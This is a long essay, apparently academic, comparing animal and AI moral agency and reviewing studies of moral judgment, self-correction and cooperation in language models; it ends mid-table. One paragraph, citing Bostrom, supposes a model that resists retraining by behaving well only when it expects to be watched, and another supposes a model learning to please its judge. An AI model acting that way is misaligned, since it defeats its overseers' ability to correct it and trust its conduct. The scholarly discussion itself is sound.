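If responsibility comes in degrees, a court still has to convict a child or not. Suppose that $c$ measures a child's understanding and self-control on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the injustice of punishing the child be $w(1-c)$ and the harm of letting the child off be $c$, where $w$ is how much worse it is to punish someone with no responsibility than to excuse someone with full responsibility. Punishment is the lesser evil if $c > w(1-c)$, which rearranges to

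$$c > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

If $w = 3$, the cut-off is 0.75, and if $w = 9$, it is 0.9. The child's abilities may grow smoothly, but the better verdict switches at a single point. That point depends partly on a value judgment, so two countries could agree on all the facts about children and still set different cut-offs.

Since courts can't measure $c$ precisely, the law uses age as a rough substitute. England and Wales have long set the minimum age of criminal responsibility at ten and Germany has set it at fourteen, but this difference isn't evidence that German children mature four years later.

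Critics can object that any such line is arbitrary, because children just below it hardly differ from those just above. Philosophers raise the same objection to thresholds for moral status, the standing that makes a being's interests matter for their own sake. A tiny difference in ability seems too small to justify a large difference in treatment. The objection is tolerable for a criminal court because some fixed rule is necessary and the exact age is only partly a convention, since three or thirty would be plainly worse than ten or fourteen.

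Simoneau-Gilbert accepts thresholds for criminal punishment but not for moral agency. A line between moral agents and everyone else is hard to place, and it could lead people to overlook some of the ways they can harm those below it, such as by betraying an animal that has come to expect goodwill. A line drawn by convention also can't support the claim that morality itself begins at a certain point. That claim requires a real difference between the minds on either side, which Korsgaard says she has found.

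### Facts about minds and uses of a word

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can investigate, such as whether apes notice their own motives, when children begin to question theirs, and how much such questioning improves self-control. If chimpanzees turned out to be able to step back from their rage, Korsgaard would have to judge Duane differently. If Duane could not register Lola's pain at all, Rowlands and Simoneau-Gilbert would have less reason to call his motive morally bad.

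Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about what each animal can do. De Waal compared Korsgaard's position to reaching the top of a tower and declaring the rest of the building irrelevant. But as Simoneau-Gilbert points out, following Simon Fitzpatrick, Korsgaard can accept that evolution built the tower gradually and still reserve the word "moral" for the top. Rowlands concedes that the difference between a moral subject and a moral agent may be one of degree. So he and Simoneau-Gilbert could agree on everything a chimpanzee can do and still disagree about whether to call it a moral agent.

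The choice of words reflects a dispute about what moral reasons are. Rowlands and Simoneau-Gilbert assume that suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks about it, so an animal can respond to its badness without reflecting. Korsgaard holds that rational beings create moral reasons through the principles they adopt. If she is right, sympathy alone can't give an animal a moral reason, however much sympathy experiments find. But experiments can show how reflection develops, and in children it seems to take years. So even if reflection makes someone a moral agent, children probably become moral agents gradually, unless we choose a required minimum of reflection.

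## What the animal evidence predicts for AI

A chatbot can write a page of reflection on whether an action is right, so a test of verbal reflection alone would rank it above every chimpanzee. Examining the parts of morality separately, as researchers do with animals, is more informative. The animal evidence suggests four predictions about AI systems.

| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
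|---|---|
| Capability alone does not supply the motive to help, so the motive follows what training rewards | Without any reward for helping, more capable models still give up more of their own goal to help others |
| Abilities such as memory and planning rise with capability, but increase cooperation only where cooperation pays | More capable models cooperate no more where it pays, or cooperate more where it doesn't |
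| Tasks that need several abilities at once appear more abruptly than the abilities themselves | Success at the whole task rises as early and as evenly as success at its parts |
| Rule-keeping depends on how rules are enforced as well as on understanding them | Models that understand a rule equally well keep it equally well, however strictly anyone has enforced it |

The prediction about helping comes mainly from primates. Burkart and colleagues found that infant care by non-mothers predicted unprompted helping in primates far better than brain size did. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that bonded animals also rely on each other, so each gains if the other thrives. Nothing comparable ties a language model to its users during training. If it helps them, it must have learned to do so from its training text or its rewards. A fair test would use kinds of help that every model knows how to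 give. Otherwise, a larger model might help more only because it is better at working out how.

Capability should matter more for cooperation, because repaying favours takes memory and patience. In repeated games, more intelligent students cooperated much more than less intelligent ones only when cooperating earned much more than not cooperating. A more capable model should also respond more strongly to incentives. If cooperation earns more only when the chance of another round is above 0.5, the model should cooperate more than a weaker one when that chance is 0.9, and less when it is 0.1.

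The prediction about combined tasks rests more on arithmetic than on animal evidence, because the success rates of independent steps multiply. If someone without permission asks an AI assistant for a confidential file, the assistant has to recognise that the file is confidential, work out that this person has no right to it, and refuse. Researchers can measure each step separately and check whether the success rate for the whole task matches the product of the rates for the steps.

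Enforcement affects how animals behave. Female cleaner fish, for example, cheat less after a male has chased them. Enforcement can also affect behavior after it ends. Heyes gives the example of Victorian children who learned to stand whenever an adult came into the room. At first they did it for the attention and smiles, but with repetition it became a habit, and some may have come to enjoy it for its own sake. Training could have a similar effect on a model. A model that follows a rule when nobody is checking therefore doesn't refute the prediction if its developers enforced the rule during training. To test the prediction, researchers would have to vary enforcement both in training and in use.

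### Where the comparison with animals is weak

Evolution selects for reproduction, while developers choose what to reward in a model. This difference weakens the prediction that capability increases cooperation only where cooperating benefits the individual. The benefit to an animal is more surviving offspring, but what counts as a benefit to a model depends on its goal, so a model trained to be considerate may cooperate where a selfish player would not.

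The prediction about helping also needs qualifying, because motives don't always match what was rewarded. Natural selection presumably favoured marmosets that fed infants, but they also feed adults. A model rewarded for polite answers might become helpful in general, or it might learn only to please whoever is judging it.

Language models also learn from human text that already states norms. Children comply with norms and enforce them before they engage in what Heyes calls commentary, and the thinking behind commentary doesn't mature until adulthood. A language model begins with commentary, so it can explain why stealing is wrong before it has had a chance to steal or had anything stolen from it.

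This difference weakens the prediction about helping, because a model may learn to be helpful by imitating considerate people in its training text, without being specifically rewarded for it. It also weakens the prediction about combined tasks, because a model may remember the right verdict on a familiar problem without working through the steps. Kilov and colleagues found signs of this when they stopped pointing out which facts mattered and several models did worse than people. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* concludes that standard tests may require little moral reasoning from models.

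Learning from text is partly an advantage for testing the prediction about rule-keeping. A young monkey usually learns a rule by being bitten for breaking it, so researchers can hardly separate its understanding of the rule from its experience of punishment. A model can understand a rule that nobody has enforced on it, so researchers can study the effects of understanding and punishment separately.

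Developers can also retrain a model's dispositions, which nobody can do with an adult chimpanzee. A fine in a game may affect a model's behavior much less than its next round of training does, so findings about punishment in animal groups may be a poor guide to how AI systems follow rules. If developers correct each failure they find, a model's good conduct may reflect those corrections more than its capability.

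The prospect of retraining could affect how a capable model behaves. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent usually has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because it is less likely to achieve its current goals if it stops pursuing them. To avoid retraining, a model that reasons this way might follow the rules when it expects its developers to be watching and break them when it doesn't. Its behaviour would then depend on enforcement, as predicted, but its good conduct under observation would be poor evidence of moral competence.

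All four predictions, particularly the one about combined tasks, are harder to test because model generations differ in training as well as size. If a new generation suddenly succeeds at a task, the cause may be a change in training rather than gradual improvement in several abilities. Giving models of different sizes identical training would not fully solve this problem, because the same training may affect a large model differently from a small one.

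### Whether intelligence brings good motives

The claim that capability doesn't supply a motive to help is part of a wider dispute. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. On this view, an AI could be very good at all three and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

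Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, with a few exceptions, the same planning ability can serve any goal. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent one that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent. The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, but doesn't depend on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could override them.

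Bostrom argues that evolution might well have given an alien from an intelligent social species loyalty to its group and resentment of free-riders, as it did us, but that an artificial mind need not have either. The animal evidence fits this view, since helpfulness in animals seems to depend on how a species lives and not simply on how clever it is.

However, as Bostrom says in a footnote, the thesis is about what is possible, not what developers are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people slide from the modest claim to the stronger one and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Developers don't choose goals at random. Bostrom says we can predict an AI's motives without relying on its intelligence if we know what its competent designers intended or which human mind it was copied from. He had in mind a detailed copy of a brain. An AI that learns from human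 text inherits far less directly from people, but that learning may still make human-like motives more likely than a goal like counting sand.

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) raises a different objection, about the meaning of intelligence. It accepts that skill at reaching goals can be combined with any goal, but argues that the AI people worry about has general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to question goals. A person brought up to count sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a more intelligent machine from doing the same.

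Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, replies that such a machine might be able to question its goal and still have no reason to change it. Someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to become a fan of the opposing team. Similarly, even if a machine whose only final goal is to count sand knew exactly what morality requires, it would have a reason not to adopt moral goals, because it would then count less sand.

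Dung's reply is convincing for an agent with a single fixed goal. It is less convincing for an agent with several vague, conflicting goals, as people have, because such an agent has to decide which matters most. Moral reflection could influence that decision, but only if the agent already cared somewhat about being moral, and intelligence alone doesn't explain where that concern would come from.

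In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Singer (1981) gives reasoning a larger role, comparing it to an escalator whose top is out of sight. People who first kept count by cutting notches in a stick had no idea that counting would lead to square roots and calculus. Ethics may have developed similarly. Suppose a woman says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers. The others will ask why, and "because it benefits me" will not satisfy them. She needs a reason everyone in the group could accept, such as that the best warriors deserve more. That reason also commits her to accepting fewer nuts if her fighting skills decline.

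Singer argues that once people have to give impartial reasons, they can come to see that their own interests matter no more than anyone else's, and that their group is only one among many. He expects the standards of rational, social beings anywhere in the universe to tend towards impartiality. Evolution would not easily remove this tendency, because the ability to reason is too useful for finding food and avoiding danger.

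Singer's examples show why reasoning well may not be enough to make someone act morally. When he wrote, 94 per cent of people in Britain did not give blood, and many of them presumably reasoned as well as the donors. Some swindlers also reason brilliantly. Singer concedes that reason can't produce action without some desire, and suggests that people act on impartial conclusions partly because they dislike inconsistency. But a swindler can be consistent by following self-interest in private and using moral arguments only to impress others. Singer thinks most people would find such a life uncomfortable because of their sympathy for others and their ties to a community, both of which an AI might lack.

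The evidence from people is mixed. Singer cites research in which children who were better at imagining themselves in another's position were also more generous, but notes that some studies found no link between moral reasoning and altruism. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis. But the Nazis persecuted many of those scientists for being Jewish, which gave them reasons to oppose the regime unrelated to their intelligence.

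Bostrom and Singer disagree less than they seem to. In Singer's account, social animals already help their relatives and friends, and reasoning then extends that help to others. If so, greater capability should widen a model's existing concern for others but not create that concern from nothing. Researchers could test this by training small and large models in two ways, one that rewards concern for a few people and one that doesn't. If Singer is right, the larger models will extend their concern to strangers more readily than the smaller ones, but only after the first kind of training.

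AI systems might widen their circle of concern and still exclude humans. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* gives a chance of over 90 per cent that cooperative beings with ethics at least as advanced as ours will dominate the world, but treats their cooperation with humans as less certain. In Singer's example, the woman has to justify herself because the others can challenge her, whereas powerful AI systems might have to justify themselves only to one another.

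### Comparing animals and AI directly

Most philosophers have reserved moral agency for humans. Behdadi (2024), in *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, considers animals and AI together and defines moral agency as the competence to take part in practices of responsibility, such as blame and moral criticism. This definition focuses more on how an individual deals with others than on what goes on inside it, which makes moral agency in animals and machines more plausible. Behdadi also thinks we should consider the consequences of calling something a moral agent before deciding whether to. Baďurová, who also asks whether animals and AI can be moral agents, points out that even humans differ in their level of moral development.

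Language models and animals seem to have opposite strengths. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that the capacity to judge and act in light of a wide range of moral norms distinguishes persons from animals, and that leading language models already show a good deal of it. They can apply general principles to particular cases and follow long documents that describe how they should behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that human moral judgment also draws on feelings, bodily experience and social life, which the models lack. If moral competence requires concern for others, current models don't have it. A chimpanzee that comforts a friend may have some of that concern, but it can't state moral principles.

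One project does put animals, people and language models on the same scale. Economists had already fitted a formula for moral preferences to the choices of people and language models when Mbau, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Kantian Morality in Non-Human Primates*, applied it to apes and monkeys:

$$U = (1-\kappa)V + \kappa K$$

Here $V$ is the value of the player's own payoff, adjusted for any dislike of inequality, and $K$ is what the player would get if both players made the same choice. The weight $\kappa$ ranges from 0, for a player who ignores $K$, to 1, for a player who considers only $K$.

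In the prisoner's dilemma that Mbau and colleagues analysed, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the partner does, but each player gets 1 more if both cooperate than if both defect. Leaving inequality aside, a player should therefore cooperate if $\kappa$ is greater than $1-\kappa$, that is, above 0.5.

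Mbau and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ at 0.593 for ten squirrel monkeys, using this game and two others. That would put small-brained monkeys slightly on the cooperative side, but a simpler model with no moral term fitted the data slightly better once they allowed for the models' complexity. For chimpanzees and bonobos, every value of $\kappa$ fitted about equally well, so the results can't show whether $\kappa$ rises with capability.

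Mbau and colleagues treat $\kappa$ as a description of choices, not as evidence of conscious moral reasoning. A monkey could get a high value because it likes one of its two options for some unrelated reason, and a language model could get one because its training text includes many discussions of how people ought to play the prisoner's dilemma.

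## Moral judgment in language models of different sizes

Developers have released language models in dozens of sizes, from ones that run on a phone to ones that need a data centre. No family of animals offers such a complete series. If moral judgment appears at some level of capability, comparing many models should show roughly where.

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) compared 75 model configurations, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. They ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. All of them judged dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as the number of people in danger, their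 ages, their social status, and whether they are crossing legally.

### Distance from human preferences

Takemoto first measured how much each factor influences a model's choices. Suppose a model spares a group 60 per cent of the time when its members are young and 40 per cent of the time when they are elderly, with everything else varying at random. Its preference for the young is then 0.2. Nine such numbers describe the model, and another nine describe the human participants as a whole. The distance between the two lists is

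$$D = \sqrt{(m_1-h_1)^2 + (m_2-h_2)^2 + \dots + (m_9-h_9)^2}$$

where $m_1$ is the model's preference on the first factor, $h_1$ is the human preference, and so on. Larger models were generally closer to people. If $S$ is the number of parameters, the curve that fitted best was

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model with ten times the parameters therefore has $10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$ times the distance, a cut of 21 per cent. Halving the distance takes $k$ times the parameters, where $k^{-0.10} = 1/2$, so $k = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

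| Increase in size | Distance that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 79% |
| 100 times | 63% |
| 1,000 times | 50% |
| 3,700 times (smallest to largest model tested) | 44% |

Agreement with people rises gradually along this curve, with no sudden jump. Each tenfold increase in model size cuts the distance by the same proportion. A smooth logarithmic curve fitted nearly as well. But Takemoto didn't try a curve with a step in it, and a jump in one of the nine preferences might not show up in a single distance that combines them all.

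The models are also widely scattered around the curve. Size accounts for half of the variation in their distance from human preferences ($R^2 = 0.50$, on logarithmic scales). After Takemoto adjusted for model family, a typical model's deviation from the curve was about as large as the effect of a tenfold difference in size. If the deviations are normally distributed, a model will be closer to human preferences than one ten times its size about a quarter of the time.

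The scatter looks narrower among the larger models. Takemoto suggests that the larger models may be converging on shared moral preferences, or may just be more consistent. A model that chose at random would have a preference of zero on every factor, so some of the apparent moral progress among small models could come simply from answering the questions more consistently.

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, also brought models' judgments closer to people's. It cuts the distance by about 30 per cent for a model with one billion parameters but by only 9 per cent for one with 100 billion, according to Takemoto's fitted equation. Release date made no clear difference, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show.

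### Agreement is not correctness

A short distance means a model shares the participants' preferences, including any bad ones. Suppose people favour the larger group by 0.5 and the group with higher social status by 0.3. A model that favours the larger group by 0.5 and ignores status is 0.3 away from them. A model that also favours high-status people by 0.3 has a distance of zero, so it counts as better aligned, although many people would say status should not decide who lives.

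Takemoto acknowledges that the distance doesn't measure closeness to any universal moral standard, and that most participants came from Western countries. The same problem affects much of the field. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

The wording of a dilemma can also affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg changed them just by relabelling the options. Takemoto expects different prompts to change the numbers but not the direction of the trend. That is plausible, but if so, the exponent of −0.10 applies only to one way of asking about one kind of dilemma.

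### Kohlberg's stages

Another approach is to score the reasons people give for a moral choice. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who began this work in the 1950s, asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug for his dying wife. It is the only drug that could save her, but the druggist charges ten times what it cost him to make, and Heinz can't raise the money.

Kohlberg paid little attention to whether people said yes or no, because either answer can rest on crude or sophisticated reasons. He sorted the reasons into six stages. The table gives an example of each, with rough figures for human adults and the results for language models from Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*

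| Stage | Basis of the judgment | Possible reason | Adults | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | He would go to prison | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | Self-interest | He needs his wife | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | A good husband would steal it | 15% | 3% |
| 4 | Law and social order | Society can't work if people steal | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | Rights and fair agreements | The right to life comes before property law | 15% | 55% |
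| 6 | Universal principles | Everyone should put any person's life above property | 5% | 31% |

Kohlberg held that people pass through the stages in a fixed order without skipping any, and that a person's stage shapes their thinking about moral problems in general. On this view, moral reasoning develops in thresholds. But psychologists have long disputed his theory. Kasat and colleagues note that people reason at different stages about different dilemmas, depending on what is at stake and how familiar the situation is. The psychologist James Rest described development as a gradual shift in how often a person uses each kind of reasoning.

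The two views can be hard to distinguish. Suppose that at 14 a girl gives stage 3 reasons 60 per cent of the time and stage 4 reasons 40 per cent of the time, and that at 16 these proportions are reversed. If a psychologist records only her most common stage, she appears to have moved up a whole stage, although her use of each stage changed by just 20 percentage points. Heyes cites evidence that scores on tests of moral reasoning rise linearly with years of education, which fits Rest's view better, though the stages could still come in roughly the order Kohlberg proposed.

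### High-stage answers from models of every size

Kasat and colleagues gave Heinz's dilemma and five others to 13 models and used other language models to assign a stage to each answer. Every model's average stage was between 5 and 6. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, had 8 billion parameters and averaged 5.17. Larger models tended to score slightly higher, but size group accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Asking a model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

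This is nearly a flat line. It can't show whether there is a threshold among smaller models, and models that average above 5 on a scale that ends at 6 have little room to improve.

Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism" because they suspect training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them. Developers reward answers that mention rights and fairness, and those ideas also define the highest stages. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap makes the test partly circular. It also makes high scores weak evidence of moral competence, since a model can learn the vocabulary without learning to judge well.

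Their evidence that this kind of training is responsible is less convincing. They say that Qwen3-30B Coder, a model specialised for programming, had less moral training and scored lower. But their own results give it an average stage of 5.33, higher than the 5.00 for Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size.

Kasat and colleagues also object that the models reason at nearly the same stage about every dilemma, and conclude that the models are not responding to the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because a philosopher who argued from human rights in all six dilemmas would be scored at the same stage each time and could still be paying close attention to the details.

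Most models' choices broadly matched their stated reasons, but some models gave high-stage reasons and then chose an action that seemed to fit a lower stage. The gap was largest in three models from the middle of the range, including GPT-OSS-120B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning. Ranking life above property and then telling Heinz not to steal at least needs an explanation. However, Kohlberg ignored people's choices because they don't reveal a stage, so assigning a stage to an action is a debatable way to detect contradictions.

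### The dispute over sudden abilities

The smooth curve for Moral Machine dilemmas and the flat one for Kohlberg's stages may seem surprising, because language models have a reputation for acquiring abilities suddenly. That reputation comes largely from Jason Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Models did no better than chance on such tasks up to a certain size and then improved quickly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts that Deep Ganguli and colleagues warned, also in 2022, that dangerous abilities might appear unexpectedly too.

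In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps were artifacts of pass-or-fail scoring, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Takemoto's distance is a continuous measure, so it should be less prone to this distortion.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, who compare models by their error in predicting text, replied that performance on some tasks stays at chance until this error falls below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". Schaeffer's objection therefore explains some jumps but perhaps not all.

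Other researchers doubt that the new abilities are separate abilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt, and that further training makes them better at following instructions. Either improvement could raise performance on many tasks. The paper also notes that researchers use "emergent" in two senses, for a sudden jump and for an ability that nobody trained directly. Moral judgment could be emergent in the second sense and still improve smoothly with size.

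Recent work hasn't ended the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models, which suggests that such changes don't require a large model. The results in *Scaling Trends* also fit a sudden transition, but the paper covers too few models to be sure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard for such claims, under which a jump should survive changes to the scoring, test questions and prompt, and researchers should look for the mechanism behind it, for instance by disabling part of the model.

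### Moral self-correction

The best-known claim of a moral threshold in language models comes from *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models of eight sizes, from 0.8 to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same human feedback. They concluded that moral self-correction, which means giving less harmful answers when told to avoid harm, emerges at 22 billion parameters.

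One test used questions that didn't include enough information to answer them, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. In another, models filled in a pronoun for someone in a particular occupation. In the third, models were asked whether a law professor should admit a student, and only the student's race varied.

| Test | With no instruction | When told to avoid bias | Size at which the instruction begins to matter |
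|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | Bias near zero in smaller models, then a sharp rise | Bias 43% lower at 175 billion, or 84% lower if the model reasons first | About 22 billion |
| Pronouns | Similar match to the real share of women in each job at every size | The match weakens | 22 billion |
| Admissions | Almost no gap in smaller models, then 15 points against Black students | 5 points in favour of Black students | 52 billion |

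The ambiguous questions are poor evidence of a threshold in self-correction, because the smaller models showed hardly any bias to correct. Their low bias scores don't show that they were fair, since a model that guesses at random between the grandfather and the grandson also scores near zero. In this test, models acquired the stereotype and the ability to suppress it at about the same size, so the larger models were more biased than the smaller ones when they weren't instructed to avoid bias.

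The pronoun test is better evidence of a threshold, because models of every size had the bias and only the larger ones reduced it when asked. But in the admissions test the change came at 52 billion parameters, and with only eight model sizes, a rapid but gradual improvement could look sudden. Training also mattered. When told to be fair, the largest model favoured white students by 15 points early in its feedback training and Black students by 10 points at the end.

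The 22-billion-parameter figure has not held up as a general threshold. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) found that all the models they tested with at least 3.8 billion parameters gave fairer answers when asked to. Phi-3, the 3.8-billion-parameter model, beat versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters on some tests, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Phi-3's safety training.

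The evidence doesn't establish the proposed new threshold of 3.8 billion parameters. The next smaller model had one billion parameters and came from a different developer, so the difference between the two models could come from training as easily as from size. A more careful reading is that a model needs some minimum ability to follow instructions, and that better training lets smaller models reach it.

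The term "self-correction" also overstates this ability, because the models follow instructions about a norm whether those instructions ask for fairness or bias. When Liu and colleagues told the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 to give biased answers, both became less fair on every task. Ganguli and colleagues could likewise make their largest model match its pronouns to employment statistics almost perfectly.

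Later studies give more reason to doubt that the models understand what they are correcting. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) reports that models can correct a stereotype without explicitly recognising it. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the correction as effective but superficial, citing evidence that it barely changes how the model represents immoral content internally. In *Self-Debias* (2026), researchers inserted a biased first step into models' reasoning. The models showed signs of noticing the problem in 12 to 33 per cent of cases, but even then they usually reached a discriminatory conclusion.

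### How to test for competence

Haas and colleagues, who distinguish moral competence from moral performance, proposed in the journal Nature in February 2026 how researchers could test for it. Their proposals address three problems:

1. **Imitation.** A model may reproduce moral arguments from its training text. Researchers should therefore write unfamiliar cases in which the obvious answer is wrong or no standard answer exists. The UAB Reporter mentions one about artificial insemination in which a father would become his own half-brother.
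2. **Many considerations at once.** Researchers should vary relevant and irrelevant details separately, and repeat each case in different wordings and formats, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.
3. **Pluralism.** Moral standards differ between cultures, so no single answer key will do. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. A model can also switch between incompatible moral outlooks, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes, so one good answer doesn't show that it has a stable view.

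*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) puts part of this into practice without deciding which answers are right. In one of its three scenarios, a model that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote five wordings of the same facts at each of five levels of harm, and ran each combination 100 times. A coherent judge may switch from waiting to acting as the harm increases, but it shouldn't switch back or change its answer because of the wording.

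None of the nine leading models met the conditions in all three scenarios. In the worst case, rewording alone changed the rate at which a model took an action by 99 percentage points. Highly capable models can therefore still be very sensitive to wording, although this maximum doesn't show how sensitive they usually are.

### When nobody points out what matters

Most test dilemmas contain little besides the morally important facts, so models hardly have to pick those facts out themselves. Kilov and colleagues examined how much this helps the models. They asked six models to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgment, and say what else they would need to know. About 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

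The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. No model did significantly worse than ordinary people on any of the five tasks. The second experiment had a similar number of judges and used 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded words and included irrelevant details.

Kilov and colleagues estimated a score $\beta$ for each model, with human answers set at zero. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is

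$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

The table converts their scores for identifying the relevant features into these chances. A dash means the model did not differ significantly from people.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Three of the six models did worse than people when they had to find the relevant facts themselves, and none did better. All six were about as good as people at explaining reasons and reaching a conclusion. The weakness was therefore mainly in noticing and weighing what matters.

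The drop is moderate, and the comparison favoured the humans because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, which may mean that the judges couldn't recognise expert reasoning. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) assess models more favourably in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, although Lazar also worked on the experiments with Kilov. They re-examined *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a test that scores a model's written analysis of a dilemma against a list of considerations that human experts wrote. Chiu and colleagues had found that neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics and programming predicted how well it did on the test.

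Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the same kind of list that the experts had written. They compared three leading models with four small ones of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 100 dilemmas.

| Models | Experts' considerations in the model's list | Score for the model's written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | 84–89% | 68–72% |
| Four small models | 81–86% | 54–58% |

Small models list almost as many of the considerations as the leading models do, but they use fewer of them in their analyses. The average gap is about 3 percentage points for the lists and 15 for the analyses. This fits the prediction that performance on a task combining several abilities lags behind performance on each ability alone.

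The scores may also understate the quality of the written analyses. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the items on the experts' lists broke the test's rule against being too specific, and rewriting them raised models' scores by an average of 18 points. But a model can score well against a list by mentioning everything that might be relevant, whereas someone asking for advice needs to know which considerations should decide the matter.

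## Cooperation and punishment among AI agents

A model that analyses a dilemma well may still choose badly when a good choice lowers its own score. To test this, researchers have language models play economic games that people and some animals have also played. The models can't spend the points they win, so these games show which choices a model makes but don't show what it would give up for someone else.

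One of the most common cooperation experiments is the public goods game. Four players each get 10 units and decide how much to put into a shared pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally among all four, including those who gave nothing. For each unit a player contributes, every player, including the contributor, gets half a unit.

| Other players who contribute all 10 | Payoff for keeping 10 | Payoff for contributing 10 |
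|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |

A player always earns 5 more units by keeping everything, but if all four players do so, each ends up with 10 units instead of 20. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) states that this conflict exists whenever the multiplier is above 1 but below the number of players.

Punishment can make free-riding less profitable than contributing if enough players punish. In many versions of the game, a player can pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. Two such fines would leave a lone free-rider with 19 units, less than the 20 from contributing.

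### Sharing a lake

More capable models have done better when cooperation benefits even a selfish player. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues had five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the copies chose their catches privately and then talked. The remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's limit. Two other scenarios, about grazing and river pollution, used the same mathematics. A group survived if its resource lasted 12 months.

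GPT-4o survived in 53 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent, Qwen-110B in 20 per cent and GPT-4 in 7 per cent. Most of the other models ruined the resource within about a month. These models are now old, but the pattern is still informative because it looks like a threshold.

Some of the abruptness comes from how the lake's fish stock regrows. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the fishing can continue indefinitely. If each tries to catch 11, the stock falls from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and the lake is empty in the fourth month. A model whose agents each cut their catch from 11 tons to 10 therefore goes from always emptying the lake to always sustaining it.

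The skills behind the restraint varied more evenly. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model on its own to choose a sustainable catch, accuracy on this task accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time. This fits the prediction that capability increases cooperation where cooperation benefits the agent, since an agent that empties the lake soon has no fish left to catch either.

### Giving when it doesn't pay

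The results look very different in a single round of the public goods game, where restraint never benefits the individual. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave each player 100 points and compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each model made 100 decisions per game. The last column covers a game in which the model divided 100 points with a partner who had no say.

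| Models (ordinary → reasoning) | Contributed to the pool | Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | Average share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
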